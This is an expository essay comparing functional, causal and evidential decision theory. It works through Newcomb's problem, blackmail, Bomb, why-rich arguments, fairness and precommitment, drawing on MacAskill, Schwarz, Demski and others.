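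This may make FDT sound as if it ignores evidence. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill gave an example in which you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Your earlier probabilities favoured avocado, yet you should obviously choose hummus. Abram Demski replied that the earlier probabilities should be used to evaluate a policy, which can prescribe a different sandwich for each result of the tasting. Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that you would prefer avocado, and that your favourite sandwich is worth 10 to you and the other 6. Always choosing avocado has an expected utility of 8.8. Choosing whichever you turn out to like has an expected utility of 10, so the earlier probabilities favour a policy of choosing hummus if you find that you prefer it.

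In general, the expected utility of a policy $\pi$ is

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_x P_\pi(x)\, U_\pi(x),$$

where $P_\pi(x)$ is the probability of observing $x$ if you have that policy, and $U_\pi(x)$ is your expected utility once you have observed it. With the sandwiches, your policy doesn't affect how likely each observation is, and your utility after an observation depends only on what the policy prescribes for that observation. The best policy therefore prescribes whatever would be best after each observation, and the two methods agree. In Mechanical Blackmail they disagree, because the probability of receiving a letter is 1 if your policy is to pay and only 0.0009 if it is to refuse.

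One of FDT's defenders, replying to MacAskill, described a bet that separates the two methods without any rare events. A good predictor offers to bet two dollars to your one on a fair coin. If you lose, you can pay or back out. If you win, the predictor pays only if she predicted that you would have paid after losing. People who would pay make 50 cents on average, and people who would back out make nothing. Once you have lost, paying costs you a dollar and gets you nothing, so a CDT agent backs out, while an FDT agent pays.

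Here a follower of FDT loses half the time, and FDT still gives the same advice. So its defenders need the claim that a person should choose by her earlier probabilities even after she has learned more, not the claim that the losing situations are rare. If she should choose that way, a loss matters in proportion to how likely it was beforehand. Otherwise it counts in full once she knows she faces it, however unlikely it was.

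Demski compares this to a distinction in game theory. If a problem is represented as a tree of possible moves, a strategy can be judged by whether it is best from the start, or by whether it is best from every point onwards, including points that the strategy makes unlikely. He associates FDT with the first standard and CDT with the second. The comparison shows that FDT's standard is coherent, but a CDT follower can accept that and still ask why she should use it when she is already at a later point in the tree.

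FDT's defenders also have to say how far back the earlier probabilities should go. If the probabilities go back to before the child in Procreation knew that she existed, FDT advises her to procreate. Demski proposes that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite process for putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do under that process. The defender who described the coin bet likewise said that FDT agents do well from the "natural" starting point, not from every starting point. This defender also admitted that considering everything, rather than only what lies downstream of you, needs justification, and that the case for it hadn't been as compelling as it should be.

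### Might you be only hypothetical?

In May 2020 a reader pointed Schwarz to an argument by the LessWrong user dxu that might provide this justification. Its first premise is that outcomes can depend on things that never happen. For example, a two-boxer may find the right-hand box empty because he would have taken both boxes if it had been full.

According to dxu, we could therefore retell each of these thought experiments from the point of view of a hypothetical person whom the predictor is considering. When you are told that you have received a threat, the story leaves open whether you are the real victim or the person the blackmailer imagines while she decides whether to send it, and the answer depends on your decision. If you pay, you are almost certainly real. If you refuse, you are very probably hypothetical, because the blackmailer will foresee your refusal and leave the real you alone.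 So you should refuse.

Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. He thought he understood dxu's point, but he found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

He is right about the literal claim. A fallible blackmailer sends some real letters to real refusers. If the nine refusers who received one all concluded that they were probably hypothetical, all nine would be wrong. dxu's result follows only if you might be someone the blackmailer merely imagines, but such people don't exist, so they can't wonder whether they are real. Read less literally, dxu's argument is that you should choose as you would want the person in the blackmailer's thoughts to choose. That amounts to using the earlier probabilities, and a follower of CDT still needs a reason to do so.

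### Might you be a simulation?

It would be different if the predictor had created a conscious simulation of you. Then two people would seem to be facing the same choice, and you might not know which one you are. But as MacAskill points out, a predictor might instead rely on your nationality or your past behaviour, which wouldn't create a second person who experiences the choice. One commenter on his essay suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious, but that is a substantial claim about minds that FDT doesn't require.

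Suppose, though, that the demon in the transparent Newcomb problem runs one conscious simulation of the participant and shows it a full box. The demon fills the real box if and only if the simulation one-boxes. The participant sees a full box and assigns probability $s$ to being the simulation. Whichever one she is, she cares only about how much money the real person gets. She follows CDT, so she treats the other's choice as fixed. She expects the other to take only the right-hand box if it is full.

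If she is the simulation, one-boxing causes the real person to get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If she is the real person, one-boxing costs her $1,000. She therefore one-boxes if

$$999{,}000\,s > 1{,}000\,(1-s), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad s > 0.001.$$

If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, one-boxing is better by $499,000 in expectation. She doesn't need subjunctive dependence to conclude this, because the simulation's choice is an ordinary cause of what the demon puts in the box.

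In Blackmail, the same reasoning is less effective. Suppose the blackmailer threatens the real person if and only if the simulation pays, and the agent, whichever of the two she is, expects the other to pay. If she is the simulation, refusing saves the real person $c$, the cost of paying. If she is real, refusing costs her $L-c$, where $L$ is the loss from refusing. So she refuses only if $s$, her probability of being the simulation, is greater than $1 - c/L$. In Counterfactual Blackmail, where the demand is $100 million and the threatened loss is $150 million, this threshold is 1/3, so she refuses if she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. With Heighn's costs of 1 and 9, the threshold is 8/9, so at even odds she pays.

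Her answer may also depend on what she expects of herself. If she is confident that the simulation would refuse, she should infer from the threat that she is the simulation, since the real person wouldn't have received one. She then has good reason to refuse. With Heighn's costs, a CDT agent can therefore be right to do whichever she expects to do, pay or refuse.

All of this assumes that the simulation cares about the real person. Another commenter on MacAskill's essay described someone who cares only about herself, whether she is the real person or the simulation. She reasons that if she is a simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. She should therefore choose whatever is best for her if she is real, which means taking both boxes or paying the blackmailer. The commenter thought that people plausibly have such selfish values.

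### Bomb

MacAskill devised a case called Bomb, which makes the objection to FDT especially vivid. You face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago predicted your choice by running a simulation of you. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and put nothing there if she predicted you would take Left. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right and so put the bomb in Left. You have a happy life, you are the last person in the universe, and you will never face another predictor.

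CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100 and taking Right, while FDT recommends taking Left. If your procedure's output were Left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty, and you would have saved $100. Suppose burning to death is as bad as losing $L$ dollars. Then being disposed to take Left costs $L/10^{24}$ dollars on average, and being disposed to take Right costs almost exactly $100. FDT therefore recommends Left unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^{26}$ dollars.

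The bomb case has the same structure as Blackmail, since the predictor plants the bomb if she expects you to pay. But there is no extortionist to defy and nobody else to protect, so taking Left is harder to mistake for integrity. The result is also far worse than in the transparent Newcomb problem, where a follower of FDT who gives up the thousand still gets the million.

One commenter asked what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the prediction doesn't depend on what you would do on seeing a bomb, and FDT, like CDT, tells you to take Right. For FDT to recommend Left, as MacAskill says it does, we have to assume that the simulation saw a bomb. A follower of CDT might then wonder whether she is the simulation, but the calculation is the same as in Blackmail, with a tiny demand and an enormous loss. If she expects her counterpart to take Right, she takes Right unless she is almost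 certain that she is the simulation.

MacAskill argues that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what state the world is in and what you would get from each act, you should choose the act with the highest utility. Both EDT and CDT satisfy this principle, so it isn't just a restatement of CDT. But it does require you to use the probabilities you have after the observation, in the special case where they are all 0 or 1. FDT's defenders reject it for the same reason they refuse to pay a blackmailer who has already written.

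Demski argues that in Bomb, people who would take Left can expect to do better, given the probabilities stated in the problem. He compares someone who complains about finding the bomb to a gambler who calls a bet irrational after losing it, though the odds were a trillion trillion to one in his favour. Another defender compares MacAskill to someone who calls the passengers on a crashed plane morons for boarding it.

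But the gambler has already lost his money and the passengers are already in the air, whereas the person in front of the bomb can still take the other box. A closer comparison would be a passenger who sees at the gate that the plane is on fire and boards anyway because planes rarely catch fire. FDT's defenders can answer that no predictor fills planes according to who would board a burning one. The difference is real, but it only explains why the disposition was good to have before the bomb was there.

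A third defender suspected that our reaction to Bomb comes from our poor grasp of tiny probabilities. Many people would hesitate to press a button that paid $100 but carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, even though pressing it would be reasonable. The defender proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This makes FDT's advice less horrifying but hardly less strange, because FDT still recommends taking a fine that you can see in Left and could avoid by paying $100. The button example also doesn't explain our reaction to Bomb, since someone who would happily press the button can still refuse to pick up a bomb that she can see.

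Another commenter thought that anyone in this situation should suspect that she had been misinformed about the predictor. This reduces the number of cases in which FDT makes its shocking recommendation. Suppose you started out thinking there was a one in a million chance that the predictor was a fraud who put a bomb in every Left box. Being disposed to take Left then costs about $L/10^{6}$ on average, so FDT recommends Right if burning to death is worse than losing $100 million. But MacAskill can stipulate that you have no such suspicion, and then FDT does recommend taking the bomb. Demski accepts this and doesn't find it implausible.

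## Does ending up poorer show that CDT's advice is wrong?

Defenders of CDT rarely dispute that people who follow it end up poorer on average in Blackmail and the transparent Newcomb problem, but they deny this shows that Donald should refuse or that the participant should leave the thousand behind. Philosophers have argued about this inference since 1978, mostly in debates between CDT and EDT over Newcomb's original problem. Much of their work also applies to FDT, although some objections that cause trouble for EDT don't.

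### Riches for the irrational

Gibbard and Harper (1978) concluded from Newcomb's problem that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards the irrationality she predicts, irrational people will get rich. Their wealth results from her policy and doesn't show that they chose well. Defenders of CDT have repeated this argument ever since. David Lewis (1981) agreed in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, saying that two-boxers like him never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". James Joyce also endorsed the argument in his 1999 book on CDT.

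Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this moral. If everybody had to accept it, a good enough predictor could enrich irrational people whatever rationality turned out to be. To test this, he imagined that the demon, who has so far rewarded a choice that CDT calls irrational, starts rewarding one that EDT calls irrational. She will now leave the million for exactly those people who she predicts will make that choice, and she convinces everyone that she will do so.

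No such problem is possible. Let $C(M|A_1)$ be the participant's probability that the million is there, given that she takes one box, and $C(M|A_2)$ the same probability given that she takes both. EDT prefers one box if and only if

$$C(M|A_1) > C(M|A_2) + 0.001,$$

where the 0.001 represents the extra thousand dollars. Suppose this holds. Then two-boxing is irrational according to EDT, so the demon rewards two-boxers. That makes $C(M|A_1)$ nearly 0 and $C(M|A_2)$ nearly 1, and the inequality is false. Suppose instead that the left side is smaller. Then she rewards one-boxers, which makes the left side larger. If the two sides are equal, neither choice is irrational and she never leaves a million. Both probabilities are then about 0, and the sides aren't equal after all. By announcing that she will reward a choice, the demon makes it the rational one according to EDT.

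Unlike Lewis, a follower of EDT can therefore never be sure, while she is choosing, that the irrational choice is the one that pays. She can consistently deny that rational people might foreseeably end up poor. Lewis concluded, with regret, that the dispute was a standoff. *Riches and Rationality*, written partly as a dialogue, opens with the same standoff. Chloe points out that Erica would be $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, whatever the prediction was. Erica agrees, still thinks she chose correctly, and asks why Chloe isn't rich.

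Lewis's argument also works for FDT if we replace the conditional probabilities with the participant's probabilities on the supposition that her procedure outputs one act or the other. If the demon predicts by modelling that procedure, and announces a reward for whichever choice FDT condemns, FDT recommends that choice. So followers of FDT can reject the moral as consistently as followers of EDT can. Lewis's reply defends CDT against the why-rich argument but gives people who don't already accept CDT no reason to do so.

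### Making yourself irrational

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man has a drug that will make him wildly irrational for a while. He takes it and starts urging the robber to shoot them. Threats are useless against someone in this state, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. It was rational for the man to take the drug, although what he does under its influence is irrational.

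Similarly, a follower of CDT can say that Donald should make himself stubborn, if he can, before Stormy decides whether to threaten him. It doesn't follow that he should act stubbornly once she has threatened him. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says he dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" for such cases, because no single thing is both rational and irrational. He says the act is irrational, and the disposition that leads to it is rational to have. He suggests using CDT to evaluate both acts and dispositions. Under CDT, it can then be rational to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also to become a person who cooperates, if other people can detect what kind of person you are.

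In March 2020, a reader called Vic suggested to Schwarz that Donald only needs Stormy to *think* he is irrational. Schwarz agreed that the reputation would help, but thought that people like Donald would also, in a sense, be better off if they really were irrational and always had been, because a good predictor would then have treated them differently.

Parfit's example shows that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts, but not that refusing blackmail is one of them. The robber gives up because of a drug, and nothing the man thinks after taking it makes any difference. Stormy stays away because of what Donald would decide if she threatened him, so a defender of FDT can say that he is safe because of how he would reason at that point. Gauthier went further and held that if a disposition is rational to have, acting on it is rational too. This is hard to believe as a general principle,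 since it would make it rational for the drugged man to urge the robber to shoot his children. FDT's defenders need a narrower principle, limited to dispositions to reason in a certain way, and the average payoffs don't supply one.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT by appealing to what we want for people we love. They say everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if the correct theory were one you had to hide from her. MacAskill replies that what you should hope for depends on her circumstances. If the predictors died long ago, and you know what is in the opaque boxes she will face but she doesn't, you should hope she follows CDT and takes both boxes. If she lives among people who burn followers of FDT at the stake, you should hope she follows a different theory.

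### Unequal opportunities

Lewis said that two-boxers had no million to take. Schwarz builds on this to object to comparing their winnings with those of one-boxers, since the two groups had different options. A one-boxer who goes home with $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who goes home with $1,000 would otherwise have had nothing. In Schwarz's view, practical rationality is about making the best of the options you have. He compares the why-rich argument to advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich.

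Ian Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, gives a more careful analogy called Bluecomb. The boxes hold the same sums as in Newcomb's problem, but yesterday a reliable observer looked at your eyes. If she judged them to be blue, she put a million in the opaque box, and otherwise she left it empty. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both. They play every month, and Blue becomes far richer than Green. But Blue gives up a thousand dollars a month by leaving the other box, and Green couldn't have done better.

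Wells prefers not to state the why-rich argument in terms of expected returns. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the expected return is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. But these figures use the probability of the million *given* each choice, so anyone who says you should maximise them has already assumed EDT. He therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which one-boxers are richer supposedly because they followed good advice. In Bluecomb the same inference would favour a theory that tells everyone to take one box, which nobody should accept. Blue-eyed people are richer there because they have better opportunities.

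The argument still fails if people know the average results in advance. Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend EDT, argued in 2012 that it is rational to adopt a strategy CDT calls irrational if everyone knows in advance that it will do better on average. But Green may also know in advance that people who take one box in Bluecomb are richer on average, and he should still take both boxes. Ahmed can reply that Green also knows his own eye colour, so the average for all players no longer describes his prospects. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on a particular view about which averages matter.

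FDT's defenders have a different answer to Bluecomb. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a predictor from a mere cause of correlated events. Their example of such a cause is a lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also tends to give them a fatal cancer. Smokers die younger, but smoking doesn't harm them. On EDT you should abstain, because smoking would be bad news about your health, but on FDT you should smoke, because whether you have the lesion doesn't depend on how you decide. They concede that someone who both takes one box and abstains from smoking deserves the usual criticism. The observer in Bluecomb is like the lesion. Being disposed to take one box couldn't have given Green blue eyes, but it would probably have led Newcomb's demon to give him a million.

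Wells's next step raises a difficulty for this answer. He supposes that the demon in Newcomb's problem scans people's brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. It isn't clear whether that makes her a predictor or something more like a lesion. MacAskill puts the difficulty more generally. Suppose some physical process tends to make people one-box and also puts the million in the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that an agent examines the process, works out what the person will do, and fills the box accordingly. FDT now recommends taking only one. MacAskill sees no reason why adding the agent should matter so much, and he doesn't see where the line would fall in a series of cases between these two.

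This is awkward for FDT, but it doesn't by itself make Newcomb's problem like Bluecomb. If the neural property amounts to being disposed to one-box, people get their better opportunities because they have that disposition. A follower of CDT will answer that *choosing* one box still doesn't give them those opportunities, since the scan came first. Both sides can describe the process accurately and still disagree about whether the choice deserves any credit.

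Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, gives another argument against what he calls the opportunity defence. In a Frankfurt case, someone acts on her own decision, but a bystander would have made her do the same thing if she had been about to do otherwise. Many philosophers conclude that she was responsible for what she did even though she had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees that she lacked the opportunity can't use the opportunity defence in Newcomb's problem. If he is right, two-boxers can keep the defence by denying the common claim that the bystander takes away her opportunity to do otherwise.

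The size of the gap may also influence us more than it should. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, asks readers to imagine Newcomb problems that someone could actually stage, with a predictor who relies on ordinary statistical patterns. Suppose she is right 60 per cent of the time. One-boxers then average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000. The why-rich argument applies as before, but four two-boxers in ten leave with $1,001,000, and the taunt loses most of its sting. Neal hopes that everyone will see that you should take both boxes in such a case. A defender of one-boxing doesn't have to agree, but should be able to say why a principle that seems compelling at 99 per cent seems so much weaker at 60. (Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require a conscious simulation of the participant. CDT would then recommend one box, and its followers would be rich too.)

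### When followers of CDT are richer

Schwarz reports a 2008 case from Frank Arntzenius in which the why-rich argument favours CDT. You must bet on one of two baseball teams, and the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90 per cent of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win or lose. Under EDT, you should bet on the Red Sox either way, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. Under CDT, you should bet on the Yankees if you still think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning after you hear the prediction.

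| What the predictor tells them | 100 people who bet on the Yankees | 100 people who bet on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | 90 people, winning $1 each | 10 people, winning $2 each |
| "You will lose" | 10 people, losing $2 each | 90 people, losing $1 each |
| Average | 70 cents won | 70 cents lost |

The two sides have swapped the methods they used in the transparent Newcomb problem. Defenders of CDT compared people who had seen the same thing in that problem, while their opponents pointed to the averages. Now a defender of CDT points to the averages, and a defender of EDT compares people who have heard the same thing.

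According to Schwarz, Ahmed answers that we should ask what is foreseeable on the evidence the agent has when she chooses. If the predictor has told you that you will win, betting on the Red Sox foreseeably pays more. If you can see that a transparent box is empty, getting a million isn't foreseeable whatever you do. Schwarz accepts this as a definition of "foreseeable" but points out that it amounts to judging decision rules by EDT's own formula. The original argument seemed attractive because it just compared bank balances and needed no such premise.

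Wells thinks Arntzenius's argument is ingenious but subtly unsound. He rejects why-rich arguments only when they compare people with different opportunities. To find a sound why-rich argument, he devised Newcomb Coin Toss, in which a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You must take the box, but you can either pay $3,000 for it or get it for free. Nobody would pay in the case as described so far.

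Now a predictor forecasts whether you will pay for the box, and sets a light. She turns it on if the box holds the cheque and she predicts that you will take it free. She turns it off if the box holds the bill and she predicts that you will pay. Otherwise she tosses a coin. You may look at the light before deciding, but if you want to decide without looking, you must pay a $2,000 fee. If she is a perfect predictor, EDT gives the two options these values, leaving out the fee:

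| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it free |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the light | −$2,000 | $1,000 |
| Light on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| Light off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on and you pay, the box must hold the cheque, because the predictor foresaw that you would pay, and in that case the light is on only if the cheque is inside. If you take the box free, there is a one in three chance that it holds the bill. So EDT recommends paying. If the light is off and you take the box free, it certainly holds the bill, whereas if you pay, there is a one in three chance that it holds the cheque. So EDT again recommends paying.

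A follower of EDT can work this out beforehand. She knows that if she looks at the light, she will waste $3,000, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and then takes the box free. She loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT knows that nothing she does will change what is in the box, so she looks, takes the box free, and gains $1,000 on average. The same fair coin determines what both of them get, so neither has better opportunities, and Wells says "goodbye to evidential decision theory". His calculations give the same result if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

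In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed argues that Wells has not described a decision problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer. One can construct four different problems from the example, and in each, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT. These objections apply only to the example, not to Wells's principle that a difference in wealth can count against a theory if everyone had the same opportunities.

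Even if Wells is right, his argument doesn't count against FDT. In his problem, the prediction affects the light but not the contents of the box. When a follower of FDT considers different outputs of her decision procedure, the coin's result stays the same, so she gains nothing by paying $3,000. She looks at the light, takes the box for free, and averages $1,000, just like a follower of CDT.

In Schwarz's version of Procreation, by contrast, a CDT child and an FDT child have the same father. By Wells's standard they therefore have equal opportunities, yet the FDT child ends up miserable. Someone who accepts that standard can use Procreation in a why-rich argument against FDT. Schwarz can't, because he thinks why-rich arguments "always beg the question", whichever theory they favour. A follower of FDT will reply that the opportunities are unequal because the father's decision depends on the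 FDT child's procedure and not on the CDT child's.

### What makes a problem fair?

FDT's defenders exclude rigged contests by comparing theories only in fair problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They admit no theory does best everywhere. If a predictor rewarded followers of "alphabetical decision theory", which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet, they could get rich. A mind reader might pay people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, and so punish followers of FDT for what they would do in a different problem. Neither contest is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares say they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

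Newcomb's problem passes this test because the demon, in their phrase, "punishes two-boxers" rather than rational agents. This answers the complaint that she targets followers of CDT, but Lewis had a different complaint. He thought that she rewards an irrational *act*, which she might do whichever theory the agent follows.

They have a better answer to Lewis. To say that a problem rewards irrationality, we need an independent reason to think that the people it rewards are irrational. We have one for alphabetical decision theory, which gives terrible advice nearly everywhere, and they think we have one for EDT, which tells people to give up a harmless pleasure in the smoking case. But calling followers of FDT irrational just repeats the claim that one-boxing is wrong. A follower of CDT can still cite FDT's advice in Bomb or Procreation, but then the objection to FDT depends on those cases.

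They point out a gap in the definition in a footnote. Suppose that someone punishes everyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona, their follower of FDT. The outcome depends only on what you do, but Fiona always loses, while a follower of CDT may win. They think we should compare her result with that of a CDT agent who is punished for acting the same way as a copy of *himself*. But they don't know how to translate problems like this in general, or whether it is always possible. Heighn's revised Procreation is a translation of this kind, and its result depends on his decision to change the father along with the child.

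Schwarz objects to the words "depends only on". If they refer to evidential dependence, followers of EDT will often do better than followers of FDT in fair problems. If they refer to dependence as followers of CDT understand it, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box. The problem is fair in a way that supports FDT only if the words refer to dependence as followers of FDT understand it. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which followers of FDT get more in the long run in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thinks that reading is peculiar and tailored to FDT.

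Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no formal definition of fairness and no general measure for comparing theories. They don't treat this as a serious threat to their case. But until somebody defines a class of fair problems without relying on one of the theories, the claim that FDT wins every fair problem is hard to distinguish from the claim that it wins by its own standard.

### Whose results should we compare?

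The same difficulty arises if we ignore fairness and just collect statistics. To compare one-boxers with two-boxers, we have to decide which of them faced the same problem. Schwarz holds fixed everything relevant that is outside the agent's control, including the contents of the boxes. Ahmed groups people by what they know when they choose. Defenders of FDT seem to count everyone who enters the experiment.

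| People we compare | Who is richer with an opaque box? | Who is richer with transparent boxes? | Theory that agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the same contents in their boxes | Two-boxers | Two-boxers | CDT |
| Those with the same information when they choose | One-boxers | Two-boxers | EDT |
| Everyone who enters | One-boxers | One-boxers | FDT |

Schwarz admits that he cannot justify his choice in a way his opponents would have to accept, but he thinks that they have no such justification for theirs either.

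The table supports Oesterheld's doubts about measuring performance. He wrote that it is fairly easy to match each plausible measure with a plausible theory. Heighn, who thinks the stated utilities are the measure, proposed an experiment to show that EDT is wrong. In it, 1,000 people, half of them with termites in their houses, play a game called XOR Blackmail.

In this game, termites do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfect predictor sends you a letter if either you have no termites and will pay her $1,000 when you get it, or you have termites and won't pay. According to EDT, you should pay, because paying would prove that you have no termites. According to CDT and FDT, you should refuse, because paying won't get rid of any termites.

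Suppose that 1,000 people who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse play the game, and half of each group have termites. Of the payers, 500 have termites, get no letter and lose $1,000,000 each, while the other 500 get a letter and lose $1,000 each, for an average loss of $500,500. Of the refusers, 500 have termites, get a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, while the other 500 lose nothing, for an average loss of $500,000. Refusing therefore looks $500 better. But a follower of EDT would count only the people who received a letter, and among them the payers lost $1,000 each and the refusers lost $1,000,000 each. Both counts use the same utilities. Heighn's experiment doesn't refute EDT, because EDT's followers haven't agreed to include people who never got a letter.

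CDT's defenders sometimes try to avoid statistics by appealing to dominance. One act dominates another if it turns out better in every possible state of the world. Whether the opaque box is full or empty, you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so two-boxing dominates. But neither act dominates if we instead divide the possibilities by whether the demon predicted correctly. If she did, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. If she didn't, one-boxing pays nothing and two-boxing pays $1,001,000.

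Dominance reasoning is reliable only if the states don't depend on what you do. Someone who enjoys smoking can't justify it by saying that they will either get cancer or not and are better off smoking in both cases, because smoking makes cancer more likely. The argument for two-boxing therefore requires a view about which kind of dependence matters. The contents of the box don't causally depend on your choice, but they do depend on it evidentially, and also subjunctively if the demon models your procedure. So the dominance argument for two-boxing relies on CDT's notion of dependence, just as the claim that Newcomb's problem is fair relies on FDT's. Making the boxes transparent doesn't change this, because FDT still treats the contents as depending on your choice after you have seen them.

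Preston Greene defends a closer connection between rationality and success in a 2018 paper, *Success-First Decision Theories*. He agrees that EDT's riches in Newcomb's problem don't vindicate it, because its success doesn't carry over to other cases. He thinks we should test decision theories roughly as we test scientific hypotheses, and look for one whose followers do well both in worlds with Newcomb problems and elsewhere. This rules out alphabetical decision theory, which does well in only one lucky environment, and avoids giving too much weight to any single case. But we still have to decide whose results to record, and CDT, EDT and FDT differ on that.

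### Which theory should a designer choose?

For a designer, much of this disagreement disappears. Someone who is building an agent before any predictor has examined it can ask which design will cause it to do best. Schwarz says everyone agrees that if you could decide, before the demon makes her prediction, whether to care about what you would get by acting otherwise, you should decide not to. CDT itself recommends this, since at that point your decision still affects what the demon does. (Whether it counts against CDT that its followers would want to change themselves is a further argument.)

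Schwarz concedes that FDT might be the best choice for purely selfish agents in a world like ours, but he would rather build an agent that follows CDT and cares about other people. He adds that which design does best depends on the environment and on how we measure success.

MacAskill doubts the best design would resemble any of the three theories. No human could calculate the expected utility of every available act at every moment, and he is glad to rely on rough rules instead. The artificial superintelligence that interests Heighn could do more of these calculations. Yudkowsky and Soares add that computer programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict, so artificial agents should expect to face Newcomb-like problems frequently. If they are right, Schwarz can't assume such problems will be as rare for the agents he builds as they are for us.

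In November 2022 one of Schwarz's readers, D, who had invented the story of Alice and Fred, gave him a case of this sort. D described a plane with three identical autopilots that control it by majority vote, in case cosmic rays damage one of them. Schwarz varied the example so that three human pilots with the same data vote on whether to fly on or divert. A pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and a disagreement suggests that something has gone wrong with one of them, in which case it is safer to divert. CDT therefore seems to tell each pilot to vote to divert, so three pilots who followed CDT would never reach their destination. Schwarz thought that, intuitively, they should vote to fly on. He found the case "at first glance, perplexing" and said it seemed to be a Newcomb-type problem that would be relatively easy to set up.

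Heighn thinks that the right theory of rational choice is the one we should build into an agent. Schwarz thinks that knowing which theory to build in doesn't settle which choices are rational, because an agent and its designer choose between different things at different times. If Stormy threatens Donald despite his disposition to refuse, his designer may still think that she built him well, and also hope that he pays this time.

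## What other arguments are there that CDT gets these cases wrong?

An engineer can give Donald a disposition that keeps blackmailers away, because she acts before they do. With enough warning, a follower of CDT could give herself such a disposition, and two arguments against CDT start from what she would do in that position. Two more arguments against CDT come from the value of information and the case of a stranded hitchhiker. Schwarz defends CDT by appealing to intuition.

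### Precommitment

Suppose a follower of CDT learns on Monday that the demon will examine her on Tuesday and put her in front of two transparent boxes on Wednesday. If she can bind herself on Monday to leave the thousand dollars, CDT tells her to do it, because binding herself will cause the demon to predict that she will one-box. For the same reason, a Donald who knows in time that Stormy is about to size him up should bind himself to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into an argument against two-boxing:

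1. With enough warning, a follower of CDT would precommit to one-boxing.
2. If it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to act, predictably, as though you had precommitted to it.
3. So it is rational to one-box.

They add that precommitment takes foresight and may cost money, while a follower of FDT gets the same benefit for nothing.

Defenders of CDT can accept the first premise and reject the second. The agent applies the same formula both times, but her act has different effects, because binding herself on Monday helps cause the demon's prediction and taking one box on Wednesday doesn't. Against a demon who is right 99 per cent of the time, the binding raises her average payoff from $11,000 to $990,010, so on Monday she would pay up to $979,010 for it. If she sees a million dollars on Wednesday, the binding costs her $1,000, so she would pay up to that much to escape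 it. In Mechanical Blackmail, where refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000, she would pay at most $100 beforehand to bind herself to refuse. Once the letter has arrived, she would pay up to $999,000 to escape the binding.

Yudkowsky proposed a test in 2010 that seems to favour the other side. A follower of CDT is offered two binding agreements, one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem, before the demon predicts, and one to give up smoking in the lesion case, before the cancer spreads. She accepts the first and rejects the second, as Simon Burgess had observed in 2004. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to her decision. They do differ when she gets the offers. But she would reject the one-boxing agreement if she were offered it again after the demon had left, so the test doesn't show that she should one-box at that point.

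The meaning of "binding" also matters. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two ideas. On the first, an agent who can bind herself has extra options, each of which leads directly to the result some course of action would have had. On the second, she has extra willpower and always carries out her plans. He points out that willpower alone doesn't help followers of standard decision theory, since they would use it only to carry out plans the theory already recommends. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, has the first idea in mind. He says a person who has bound herself is like an automaton. She takes one box on Wednesday, but she doesn't decide to. So he thinks a rational agent might end up one-boxing, although nobody can rationally decide to one-box.

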